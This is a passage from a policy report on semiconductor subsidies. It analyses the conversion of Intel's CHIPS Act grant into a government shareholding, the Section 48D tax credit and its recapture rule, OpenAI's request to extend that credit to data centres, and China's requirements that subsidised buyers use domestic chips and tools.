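As with other grants, payment depended on milestones. According to Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), Commerce could suspend payments or cancel any part of the award if Intel missed a project's clawback date. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the later share deal, so his account is partisan, but it quotes the agreement and Intel's public filings.

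The agreement also limited Intel's freedom to sell its foundry, the business that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry is the main American-owned alternative to TSMC for leading-edge logic, and the government did not want to pay for plants that Intel then sold. If Intel made the foundry a separate private company, it had to keep at least 50.1% of it. If the foundry became a public company and Intel was no longer its largest shareholder, selling more than 35% to a single buyer could count as a change of control.

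Intel had a second award, under the Secure Enclave programme, to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. The government announced the award, worth up to $3 billion, in September 2024. Its terms are secret, and Intel refused to show them to Paisner.

### How the payments stopped

In December 2024 Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told investors that the company had an "ironclad agreement" and had reached about a third of its milestones. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025. Then the payments stopped while the new administration renegotiated its predecessor's awards. Ars Technica (2026) cited a former official who said some people in the Commerce Department had doubted that the government should support a "failing incumbent".

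By the end of June 2025, Intel had requested $850 million that, according to Paisner, it had earned but not received. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, and in July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that it would slow construction in Ohio. These problems could have justified withholding money for milestones that Intel had not reached, but they do not explain why Commerce was slow to pay for work already done.

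On 7 August President Trump called on Tan to resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Four days later Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary at the White House. Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that Intel give the United States 10% of the company, and that Tan had agreed to consider it. Lutnick gave a friendlier account, reported by Calcalist, in which Tan had told him at an earlier meeting that he did not want the CHIPS Act money. Neither man explained why.

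Court papers made public in November 2026 describe the final week, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's reporting on them. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for Intel's directors recorded his warning that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the economic terms as unattractive. Two days later, on 22 August, the directors approved a deal.

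Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can improve the details of a deal it does not feel free to refuse.

### What each side received

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, sets out the exchange. The government agreed to pay the rest of the main grant at once and to continue the Secure Enclave payments. Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, equal to 9.9% of the company.

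| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid part of the main grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million, issued at once | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, held in escrow | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

A third party holds the shares in escrow until the government pays. With each Secure Enclave payment, the government receives one share for every $20. If it has not paid the full amount when the programme ends, for whatever reason, it receives half of the remaining shares without paying for them and Intel cancels the rest. If the government paid nothing for Secure Enclave, it would still receive 79 million shares.

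The shares give the government little formal control. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote as the board recommends except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would badly damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares in the first year, and since August 2026 it has been able to sell them only through broad public offerings.

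Five days after signing the share deal, Commerce and Intel amended the funding agreement. The table follows Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August.

| Term of the 2024 agreement | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Project milestones | Removed, after Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs |
| Profit sharing | Removed |
| Workforce terms | Removed, except where the law requires them |
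| Most other restrictions | Removed |
| Expansion Clawback | Kept |
| Technology Clawback | Kept |
| Limits on the use of funds | Kept: no spending on foreign facilities, dividends or buybacks |
| Limits on a change of control | Kept only for deals with prohibited persons or foreign entities of concern |

Intel announced that the deal would eliminate the "existing claw-back" on the $2.2 billion it had already received. This probably refers to the rules on finishing projects late, because the later filing keeps both clawbacks tied to the limits on China.

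The loss of the milestones matters most in Ohio, where Intel risked losing money under the old terms if it delayed its plants for too long. Intel has now been paid in full, and the contract no longer restricts its schedule.

The CHIPS Act may still impose some limit. It tells the Secretary to set target dates for projects and to recover money progressively from companies that miss them, with waivers for delays that a company could not foresee or control. Commerce released Intel from its duties only "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". A later Secretary could therefore argue that the statutory rule survived, though it would be hard to apply to an agreement without milestones.

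### The warrant on Intel's foundry

The government took a warrant in place of most of the old limits on selling the foundry. The warrant lets it buy another 240.5 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51%. The warrant expires in August 2030.

If Intel sold control of the foundry when its shares were trading at $40, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $9.6 billion. Intel would receive that $4.8 billion, whereas a clawback would take cash from it. The cost would fall on the other shareholders, who would own a smaller part of Intel and would probably press the board not to sell control of the foundry.

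This penalty depends on Intel's share price. At $25 the government would gain $1.2 billion, and at $20 or less the warrant would be worthless. The penalty therefore deters a sale least when Intel is doing badly, which is when a company is most likely to sell its plants. A contractual ban on a sale would apply at any share price.

The warrant also does not restrict who can buy the foundry. The remaining change-of-control rule stops Intel from selling to a Chinese state company, for instance, but a sale to an American or Taiwanese company would only trigger the warrant. The funding agreement might not prevent a sale to TSMC, which would deprive AI chip designers of their main alternative supplier of leading-edge logic. Competition authorities and the committee that reviews foreign investment could still object.

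### How the exchange changed the government's leverage

Intel and the government agreed to remove the conditions in Intel's grant contract. They did not need consent from anyone outside the contract, including the workers who might have used the childcare and the towns that expected a plant. The two China clawbacks, which are part of the statute, remained.

Before the share deal, Commerce still held 72% of Intel's main grant. It could have used that money to insist on the terms Intel had signed, such as finishing the Ohio plants. Instead, it used the money to obtain shares, which the grant agreement had never mentioned, and then paid out everything that was left, so it can no longer withhold the main grant.

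The main penalty for breaking the remaining terms is now repayment. Intel said in its filing that Commerce may be able to recover some or all of the awards after a breach. To do so, the government must prove a violation and then collect billions of dollars from a company that has probably spent the money on buildings and machines.

The government's new role as a shareholder slightly further weakens its threat to demand repayment. If Intel had to repay the full $7.865 billion, its value would fall by about that amount, and the government's 9.9% stake would lose roughly $780 million. The government would still gain far more from the repayment than it lost on its shares. The political obstacle is probably larger, since an administration that has presented Intel's recovery as its own success would have to damage the company.

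Commerce still has some other leverage over Intel. It has not yet made some of the Secure Enclave payments, which depend on Intel's progress, and it decides on export licences and advises on tariffs. The share agreement also lets Commerce change the terms without Intel's consent to comply with future changes in federal law. For example, if Congress imposed a new obligation on companies in which the government holds shares, Commerce could add it to Intel's agreement.

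The episode may make conditions harder to attach to later awards. Intel found that a signed agreement did not guarantee timely payment, and it warned in a notice to investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain". A company that expects the government to reopen an award's terms will want more money up front, or will agree to less in return.

### The case for the exchange

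Holding shares lets taxpayers benefit if Intel recovers. An ordinary grant brings the government no direct financial return, even if the company thrives. Profit sharing would have brought in money only from projects that beat their forecasts, and the 2023 notice capped it at 75% of the grant, whereas the value of shares has no cap.

The price also favoured the government. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, while Intel and the government had agreed on an average price of $20.47. This gave the government an immediate paper gain of more than $2 billion, assuming it eventually makes all the Secure Enclave payments.

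Intel received cash at a difficult moment and no longer risked losing the $2.2 billion if its projects ran late. The company called this "permanency of capital". This matters for a foundry because customers who design chips for Intel's process need to know that its plants will still be running several years later. Government backing might reassure them, and Shapiro had told Intel to consider the value of the administration's support in dealing with such customers.

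There was also a strategic argument against strict milestones. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips in the United States, and if it failed, American AI developers would depend even more on TSMC. Because Intel lacked customers for its new plants, the argument went, strict milestones would have rewarded it for building capacity that nobody had ordered.

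In the last comparable rescue, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis that began in 2008, and taxpayers lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*). The government had accepted that risk to keep a large employer in business, and a similar argument applies to Intel.

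### The case against it

Paisner's central objection is that Intel gave away shares for money it was already owed. The objection is most convincing for the $850 million Intel had requested for completed work. It is weaker for the other $4.8 billion of the main grant, because Intel would have had to reach further milestones to get it and might have missed some. The objection is also strong for Secure Enclave, because Intel promised shares for payments the government had already agreed to make, and Intel must still meet the programme's terms to receive them.

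A rough calculation shows why the board found the offer unattractive. Intel issued 274.6 million shares for the main grant, worth about $6.9 billion at $25 each, and received $5.7 billion for them. Existing shareholders therefore lost about $1.2 billion compared with Intel never receiving the rest of the grant, and the full $6.9 billion compared with Intel receiving it under the original agreement. Intel also benefited from immediate access to cash and release from its duties, but the size of these losses suggests that the board accepted the deal partly to keep good relations with the administration.

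Paisner also argues that the deal is void because the CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but has no provision for taking shares. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transaction unauthorised. The 2023 notice allowed direct funding through "other transactions", a flexible type of government contract, but it is unclear whether that covers buying a tenth of a company. The case began in a Delaware state court, and Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported in April that Commerce had moved it to federal court. A judge there will hold a hearing on 10 December 2026.

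Some Democrats criticized the deal for opposite reasons. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, where Intel employs about 18,000 people, called the plan "corporate extortion". Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the government had been too generous. In a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she wrote that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached". The two criticisms are compatible, because the government took a great deal from Intel's shareholders but gave up most of its power to decide what the company did with the public's money.

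The government's stake carries other risks. Commerce has conflicting roles because it owns part of Intel and also awards grants to its rivals. Some analysts expected companies to order chips from Intel to please the president. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned that foreign governments might treat it differently under their subsidy laws. It also warned that American states and other public bodies might ask for shares in return for their own grants.

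### Awards to other companies in 2025 and 2026

The other four large awards for AI chips, to TSMC, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, have remained grants and loans. Commerce has rewritten parts of many older agreements, as GAO found, but it has mostly sought shares from smaller companies that need new money.

New funding notices have fewer social terms. In October 2025 Commerce reopened its programme for companies that make chip materials and tools. The amended version of NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* for these suppliers asks for a strategy to recruit and train workers, but its workforce section does not require a childcare plan. It encourages agreements with construction unions only where they are practical and cost-effective. The requirements Congress wrote into the law remain, including the ban on using the money for buybacks and the commitments to train disadvantaged workers.

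The supplier notice leaves the form of each award open, so Commerce can ask for shares. The department was more direct about research money. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), a law firm's guide for applicants, warned that the department might expect a financial return such as an equity stake. The research terms of April 2026 confirmed this.

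The clearest examples are the seven preliminary agreements of July 2026, which would give the government minority stakes. The largest sums would go to GlobalFoundries (up to $300 million for optical data links), Kepler (up to $245 million for AI memory) and Multibeam (up to $140 million for tools that help stack and connect chips). Cytera praises this funding for avoiding "permanent state ownership", which is accurate only if the government eventually sells its shares.

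It is less clear whether Commerce will take shares under four further agreements from October 2026, worth up to $389 million. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) lists the recipients: the fusion companies Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the chipmaker Vertical Semiconductor and the quartz producer Sibelco. It mentions no stakes, but the final awards could include them, since these are also preliminary agreements for research money.

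The practice extends beyond chips. CFR's *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* counts about 30 government deals in companies, including the nuclear firm Westinghouse and several producers of critical minerals. A former Commerce official told WIRED that the administration wants companies to give back "in cash", according to Raw Story's *Insider reveals 'in cash' demand behind Trump's chipmaker 'extortion' deals* (2026). Under the 2023 terms, companies were expected to give back mainly through their conduct, such as training workers and providing childcare. Shares can earn the government money without requiring the company to change its conduct.

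## The US tax credit for chip plants and its repayment rule

Intel could trade away most of its grant terms because they were in a contract. The terms of the CHIPS Act's other large subsidy, the Section 48D tax credit, are in the tax code instead. Any company that meets them gets back a share of the cost of building and equipping a chip plant. If the company then expands chipmaking in a country of concern, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can take the credit back, which is called recapture.

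### Who qualifies, and for how much

The plant's main purpose must be to make chips or chipmaking equipment. Its owner can't be a foreign entity of concern, and must not have made a forbidden expansion in the same tax year. The IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024) contains the detailed rules and defines chipmaking much as the grant rules do. The credit covers buildings, tools and other depreciable property that the plant needs to operate, but not offices.

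The original rate was 25% for property entering service from 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 2025, raised it to 35% for property entering service after 2025. Leddy notes in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the law did not change the credit's expiry date. As a result, the higher rate partly rewards decisions companies had already made. A company that began a $20 billion plant in 2023 and opened it in 2026 could receive $2 billion more than it expected, without building anything extra.

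A company that owes little tax can take the credit as a cash payment if it registers with the IRS before filing its return. This matters because even a large chipmaker can lose money for years while it builds. The government can reclaim any overpayment. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, it can also add a 20% penalty unless the company had reasonable cause for the mistake.

Construction must begin by 31 December 2026. A company can meet this deadline by starting significant physical work, such as digging or pouring foundations, or by incurring at least 5% of the total cost, which would be $1 billion for a $20 billion plant. It must then keep building. The IRS treats that requirement as met if the property enters service within ten calendar years of the year construction began. A plant started in December 2026 could therefore open as late as December 2036 and still earn the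 credit.

The IRS also allows several buildings to count as a single project, so work on one may secure the credit for the rest. A company that relies on this takes some risk, because the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule in advance on whether construction has begun. It also refused to list industry downturns as an acceptable reason to pause construction.

The credit will probably cost more than the grants. Congress set aside $39 billion for grants but put no ceiling on the credit. At the current 35% rate, companies would earn $39 billion in credits on about $111 billion of qualifying investment. They have announced more than $825 billion of private investment since the CHIPS Act passed, according to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진*. Some of the announced plants may never be built, and others may start too late to qualify, but the credit would still exceed the grants if 14% of the announced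 investment qualified at the current rate.

### How recapture works

The ten-year term begins when the subsidised property enters service. A plant that opens in stages therefore has a separate term for the credit on each stage. The last plants to qualify could remain subject to recapture until 2046.

Recapture is triggered by a "significant transaction" that materially expands chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The IRS took its definitions of expansion and legacy chips largely from the Commerce Department's rule on grants, including the 5% limit on capacity growth. The IRS measures growth from the foreign plant's capacity when the US property enters service. As with grants, the limit covers the company's whole affiliated group.

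The final tax rule sets no minimum size for a significant transaction, and covers any investment, loan, gift, acquisition or joint venture that leads to a material expansion. A company with a CHIPS Act award instead uses the definition in its funding agreement. If Commerce negotiated a generous threshold for the grant, that threshold also protects the company's tax credit, which may be worth far more than the grant.

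The rule is less clear about joint research and technology licensing. The IRS counts sensitive work of this kind with a foreign entity of concern as a significant transaction. It rejected requests to drop this item, reasoning that companies might use such deals to get around the rule. But recapture requires a significant transaction "involving the material expansion" of capacity. On a literal reading, a research deal that adds no capacity would not trigger recapture, which would leave the credit without a real equivalent of the Technology Clawback.

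The company must repay the full amount of every credit still within its ten-year term, which is added to its tax bill for the year of the expansion. The repayment on a credit is the same whether the expansion comes in the first year of the term or the ninth. The company also cannot claim the credit on any property that enters service in the year of the expansion.

PwC's *Final regulations are issued on Section 48D credit* notes that the general recapture rule for investment credits also applies. Under that rule, a company that sells the property or stops using it for its original purpose within five years must repay a share of the credit, and the share falls by a fifth each year. Congress was therefore much stricter about building a new plant in China than about closing the subsidised plant in the United States.

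A company that makes a forbidden expansion repays nothing if it shows, within 45 days of being notified by the IRS, that it has stopped or abandoned the transaction. Companies asked which documents would be enough and suggested cancelled contracts, withdrawn work permits or a board resolution. The IRS declined to provide a list because the answer depends on the facts of each case.

The option to cure a violation weakens the deterrent, because a company could start a forbidden project and drop it only if the IRS noticed, losing what it had spent on the project but keeping the credit. It could not repeat this indefinitely, since the rule forbids evasion through a series of transactions. If the IRS found the expansion only after the plant had opened, the company would presumably have to shut down the new capacity, although the rule doesn't specify what abandoning a finished plant would involve.

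### A $20 billion plant

In the IRS's example of recapture, a company puts $1 million of property into service and receives a $250,000 credit. The following year it expands in a country of concern and has to repay the full credit. A real chip plant is larger and usually opens in stages.

Suppose a company starts building a $20 billion plant in Ohio in December 2026 and the full cost qualifies for the credit. The first stage costs $12 billion, enters service on 1 July 2028 and earns a credit of $4.2 billion. The second costs $8 billion, enters service on 1 July 2031 and earns $2.8 billion. The table shows what the company would lose if it opened a new plant for advanced chips in China and did not use the 45-day cure. It assumes that the company has no other US plants and claims each stage's credit when that stage enters service, although the law also lets companies claim part of the credit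 during construction.

| Year of the Chinese expansion | Credit lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Nothing | No US property is in service yet |
| 2030 | $4.2 billion | Only the first stage is in service |
| 2031 | $7 billion | The company repays $4.2 billion and cannot claim the second credit |
| 2035 | $7 billion | Both stages are within their ten years |
| 2039 | $2.8 billion | The first term ended in mid-2038 |
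| 2042 | Nothing | Both terms have ended |

The full $7 billion is more than TSMC's entire grant for three plants in Arizona, so for a company building on this scale in the United States, recapture is a larger threat than losing its grant.

SK Hynix could fill its empty building in Dalian during the gap before its Indiana plant opens. If it had no other US property earning the credit, it would have nothing to repay, and the larger Dalian plant would become the baseline for measuring later growth. The Expansion Clawback has no such gap, because its ten years have already begun.

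### How the credit differs from a grant

| | Section 48D credit | CHIPS Act grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Any company that meets the statute | Companies that Commerce selects |
| How the terms are set | By Congress and general tax rules | Partly by negotiation |
| Start of the ten-year limit | When each part of the US plant enters service | Date of the award |
| Advance notice of plans in China | Not required | Required |
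| Repayment after a breach | All credits still within their term | Full award, unless the Secretary waives it |

Commerce could ask Intel for childcare, profit sharing and, later, shares in the company because it could choose whether to fund Intel and when to pay. The IRS has no such choice with the tax credit, so it cannot deny a plant the credit because the company is buying back shares or has no plan for training workers. It also cannot offer a higher rate to a company that promises to package AI chips in the United States.

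This makes the credit more dependable for companies and less useful to officials who want something in return. A new administration can reopen a funding agreement, as Intel found, but it needs Congress to change the credit's rate or recapture rule. Recapture is also harder to negotiate away. The rule has no equivalent of Commerce's mitigation agreements. Companies asked the IRS to forgo recapture whenever a transaction did not breach their funding agreement, but the IRS only aligned its definition of a significant transaction with Commerce's. If the Commerce Secretary excused SK Hynix for an expansion in Dalian, the IRS would still have to apply its own rule.

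The credit's weak point is detecting violations. The IRS considered requiring companies to keep special records of their activities in countries of concern, but decided that ordinary business and tax records were sufficient. One commenter proposed a short set of questions to accompany the yearly tax return, but the final rule did not include it. An auditor in the United States would therefore have to work out from a company's ordinary accounts whether a plant in Wuxi had added a production line. Companies asked for one agency to administer both sets of limits, but the IRS replied that it had no power to arrange this.

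Enforcement of the repayment rule is difficult for outsiders to judge because tax information is confidential. Federal law generally bars the IRS from disclosing a company's tax information and lets it share that information with other agencies only for specified purposes, so the IRS could recapture even a billion dollars without announcing it. The Commerce Department announces the size of its grants, but the public usually learns how much a company earned from the credit only if the company reports it to investors.

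### The fight over renewal

Several bills before Congress would keep or widen the credit. On 19 November 2026, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a five-year extension, S. 5809, which went to the Senate Finance Committee. Samsung's main American site is in Texas, and TSMC's is in Arizona. Cornyn presented the bill as a way to "outcompete China" in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

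Other bills would change what the credit covers. The SEMI Investment Act would add materials used in chipmaking, and its House version would extend the credit through 2031. The STAR Act would extend the credit and add chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *US introduces act to add tax credits for chip designers*. The Semiconductor Superiority Act would confirm that the credit covers chip plants in space, a question the IRS declined to settle in 2024.

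The credit has support from both parties. In August, Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Finance Committee, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, issued a joint statement supporting renewal. In late November the industry was still pressing for a vote before the end of the year. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though the next Congress could revive the credit and backdate it.

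The industry mainly argues that chip plants can be built in many countries and that other governments are competing for them. SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, points to tax incentives in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and has warned that the credit's expiry would threaten billions of dollars of planned investment (SEMI, 2026). The think tank ITIF, in *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), considered the credit more important than the grants. It cited a forecast that the US share of the world's advanced logic capacity would rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28% in 2032.

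In November, Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued that a credit that lasts is worth more than a high rate that soon expires, because a company needs years to choose a site, obtain permits and build. He wanted Congress to extend the credit to 2032, a year later than the Senate bill would. He also argued that tariffs could not replace the credit, because a tariff gives a company a reason to build in the United States but does not help it pay for the plant.

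Gelsinger's point about timing is stronger than the investment totals the industry cites. Those totals include plants that companies might have built anyway, and nobody has separated the credit's effect from the effects of AI demand and tariffs. The deadline may provide some evidence. If companies break ground on many plants in late 2026 and few in 2027, that would show that the credit affects at least when they build.

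The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the credit to end. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026) calls it a data centre subsidy and argues that letting it expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI build-out. In *Tax Cuts are Better than Central Planning* (2024), Michel told a congressional committee that broad tax cuts on investment were better than support for chosen industries.

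Erica York of the Tax Foundation, another think tank, made a similar argument about the original chip subsidies. York preferred full expensing, which lets companies in every industry deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting a $20 billion investment reduces a profitable company's tax by $4.2 billion. Most of the benefit comes from receiving that reduction early, because the company could otherwise have deducted the cost over several years. The 35% credit on the same investment is worth $7 billion outright. Full expensing would remove a tax obstacle to building but do little to offset the higher cost of building in the United States.

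The credit goes to chipmakers and helps data centre owners only if it leads to more chips or lower prices, so Michel's description of it as a data centre subsidy is only partly right. While AI chips are scarce, a manufacturer can keep much of the benefit as profit. The credit also supports plants that make chips for cars and phones. Ending it would reduce support for AI only slowly, because plants begun before the deadline can keep earning it for another decade.

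A lapse would also reduce the government's influence over where companies expand. The Congressional Research Service notes that fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, was the last for which the Commerce Department was due to receive CHIPS Act money for plants. A company that began a US plant in 2027 without either subsidy would accept no new limit on its chipmaking in China. The limits attached to earlier subsidies would continue but gradually expire.

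### OpenAI's request to include data centres

In a letter dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, responded to a public consultation on AI by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked the administration to work with Congress to widen the 35% credit. OpenAI wanted it to cover AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electrical grid, such as transformers and the special steel in them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

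In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, Lehane argued that the wider credit would "lower the effective cost of capital" and attract private money. Data centres need huge spending before they earn anything, so a 35% refund would reduce how much a developer had to borrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly repeated the request after the letter became news, DZRH News reported in *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025).

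The proposal quickly drew opposition. In November 2025, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to White House officials, which said that Congress had created the credit to bring chip supply chains back to the United States and objected that OpenAI wanted to "repurpose" it for its own data centres. The Bloomberg opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* complained that tax credits came with "no enforceable strings attached" and urged Congress to tie any support to measurable public benefits.

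Congress has not adopted the idea, and none of the bills Leddy describes would cover data centres. In May 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other groups, some representing AI and cloud companies, asked Congress to extend the credit. SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) says they also wanted it to cover chip design and research, but does not mention data centres. The politics had become harder by then. When members of Congress began to question credits for Meta's data centres in October, Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, described their scrutiny as a response to "widespread voter backlash".

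OpenAI's proposal would have changed who receives the subsidy. The credit goes to the company that builds or buys the qualifying property and puts it into service. Under present law, that company is a chipmaker such as TSMC or Micron, and OpenAI benefits only through the supply of chips. If data centres qualified, an AI developer that owned a $20 billion site could receive up to $7 billion from the government. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected OpenAI to be among the largest beneficiaries. If a developer rented its computing capacity, the credit would go to the landlord or cloud company that owned the equipment, and the developer would gain only if its rent fell.

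The existing recapture rule would hardly restrict these new recipients. It penalises companies for expanding chipmaking in a country of concern, and AI developers and cloud companies do not own chip plants there. They could build data centres abroad, or sell access to their models in almost any way, without risking the credit. To influence how they used the money, Congress would have to add conditions to the statute, which could include safety terms, and the IRS would need help from an agency that could check compliance.

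The proposals to cover chip design have more support and would also bring the subsidy closer to AI developers. They could make Nvidia and AMD direct recipients, along with Google and Amazon, which design chips and develop AI models. These companies have no chip plants to expand in China either, so the current repayment rule would give the government little more influence over them than it has now.

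## China's requirement that subsidised buyers use Chinese chips and tools

The US tax credit would pay AI developers directly only if Congress extended it to data centres or chip design. China already subsidises data centres, and since 2025 its officials have reportedly told their owners to install Chinese AI chips. Officials have also told chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. Most of these conditions are unpublished and are known from press reports citing unnamed sources.

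### How state money reaches chips and data centres

The central government invests in chipmaking mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. Its third phase, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $49 billion) in capital, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). That is more than the $39 billion Congress set aside for US chip plants, though the fund may recover its money by selling the shares.

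Most Chinese data centres have received state funding, which comes from many levels of government. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data centre projects in China had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

Cities also subsidise developers who rent computing capacity. In July 2025 Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology published *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, a list of measures that includes 600 million yuan (about $85 million) in vouchers for compute. The city repays up to 30% of a company's rent for AI computing. With help from its districts, it can repay small, young companies the full rent for up to a year.

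The other large subsidy is cheap power. Fortune (2026) reported that electricity can cost as little as five US cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) calls power one of Beijing's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

### The conditions and their legal status

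| What the condition covers | Requirement | What a company gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in new data centres | Domestic chips only | Any state funding | Unpublished; two unnamed sources |
| Electricity for data centres | Domestic chips | Up to half off the power bill | Unpublished; unnamed sources |
| Tools in new chip plants | At least 50% Chinese | State approval to build or expand | Unpublished; three unnamed sources |
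| Computing facilities in Shanghai | "Self-reliant" facilities | Construction support of up to 10% | Published in July 2025 |
| National data centre network | 80% domestic technology | Not known | Reported draft from June 2026 |

In November 2025 Reuters reported that data centre projects in China with any state funding could use only domestically made AI chips. According to the story, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or to cancel their orders. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters's two sources did not identify the regulator behind the guidance, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied to the whole country. One source said that a project in a north-western province that had planned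 to use Nvidia chips was now on hold.

As reported, the condition applies to buyers that have accepted any amount of state money. If a private company planned to spend $1 billion on Nvidia processors and had accepted a $10 million grant from its city, the guidance would cover the whole purchase. The reports do not mention whether the company could avoid this by returning the grant.

The Financial Times reported in the same week that local governments were cutting the power bills of some large data centres by up to half. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) says the cuts go to sites that use domestic chips instead of foreign ones. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* reports that the discounts come from energy-rich provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and benefit companies including ByteDance,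 Alibaba and Tencent.

The discount seems designed to cancel out the lower power efficiency of Chinese chips. Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*, cites the newspaper's estimate that they are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A chip that is 50% less efficient needs twice the electricity for the same work, so a 50% discount makes its power bill equal to that of an H20 at the full price. A chip that is 30% less efficient needs about 1.43 times as much, so its discounted bill would be 29% lower than the H20's.

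The electricity savings are small compared with the cost of the hardware. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At five cents each, halving the price would save about $22 million a year, while the processors for such a site would probably cost well over $1 billion. A company that strongly preferred Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to switch for the discount alone.

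Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show through their procurement tenders that at least half of the chipmaking equipment will be Chinese. Officials typically reject applications that fall short, but they are flexible when tools are scarce and relax the requirement for advanced production lines, for which China does not yet make all the equipment. One source said the authorities eventually want plants to use only Chinese tools.

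This condition is formally tied to approval rather than subsidies, so a chipmaker that had never taken a subsidy would still need the approval. In practice, approval and subsidies overlap because the Big Fund has invested in leading Chinese companies such as SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC.

The published policies are milder than the reported guidance. In March 2025 the Shanghai commission set a target in *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025) for more than 70% of the city's AI computing capacity to be 自主可控 (roughly "independently controllable") by 2027. The document attaches no penalty to missing the target. A year earlier, the city had aimed for more than half of the chips in new AI computing centres to be domestic by 2025.

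The July 2025 measures are closer to a subsidy condition, because they offer the construction support only for 自主 ("self-reliant") computing facilities. They do not forbid facilities that use foreign technology. Neither document defines the term it uses, so it is unclear whether a processor designed in China would qualify if a foreign company manufactured it or supplied its memory.

National policy is moving in the same direction. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a five-year plan, still a draft in June 2026, for a national network of AI data centres running on 80% domestic technology. In September the government published its plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026) reports that the plan gives priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated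 circuits". This policy goal covers every stage of the industry but does not require data centres to buy particular products.

### Sales of Chinese AI chips

Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia in the number of AI processors it ships in China. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) takes these figures from a report by the research firm IDC that Reuters had seen. Huawei had 28% of the market, Alibaba's chip business T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together they had 47%, not counting several smaller Chinese suppliers that IDC also tracked.

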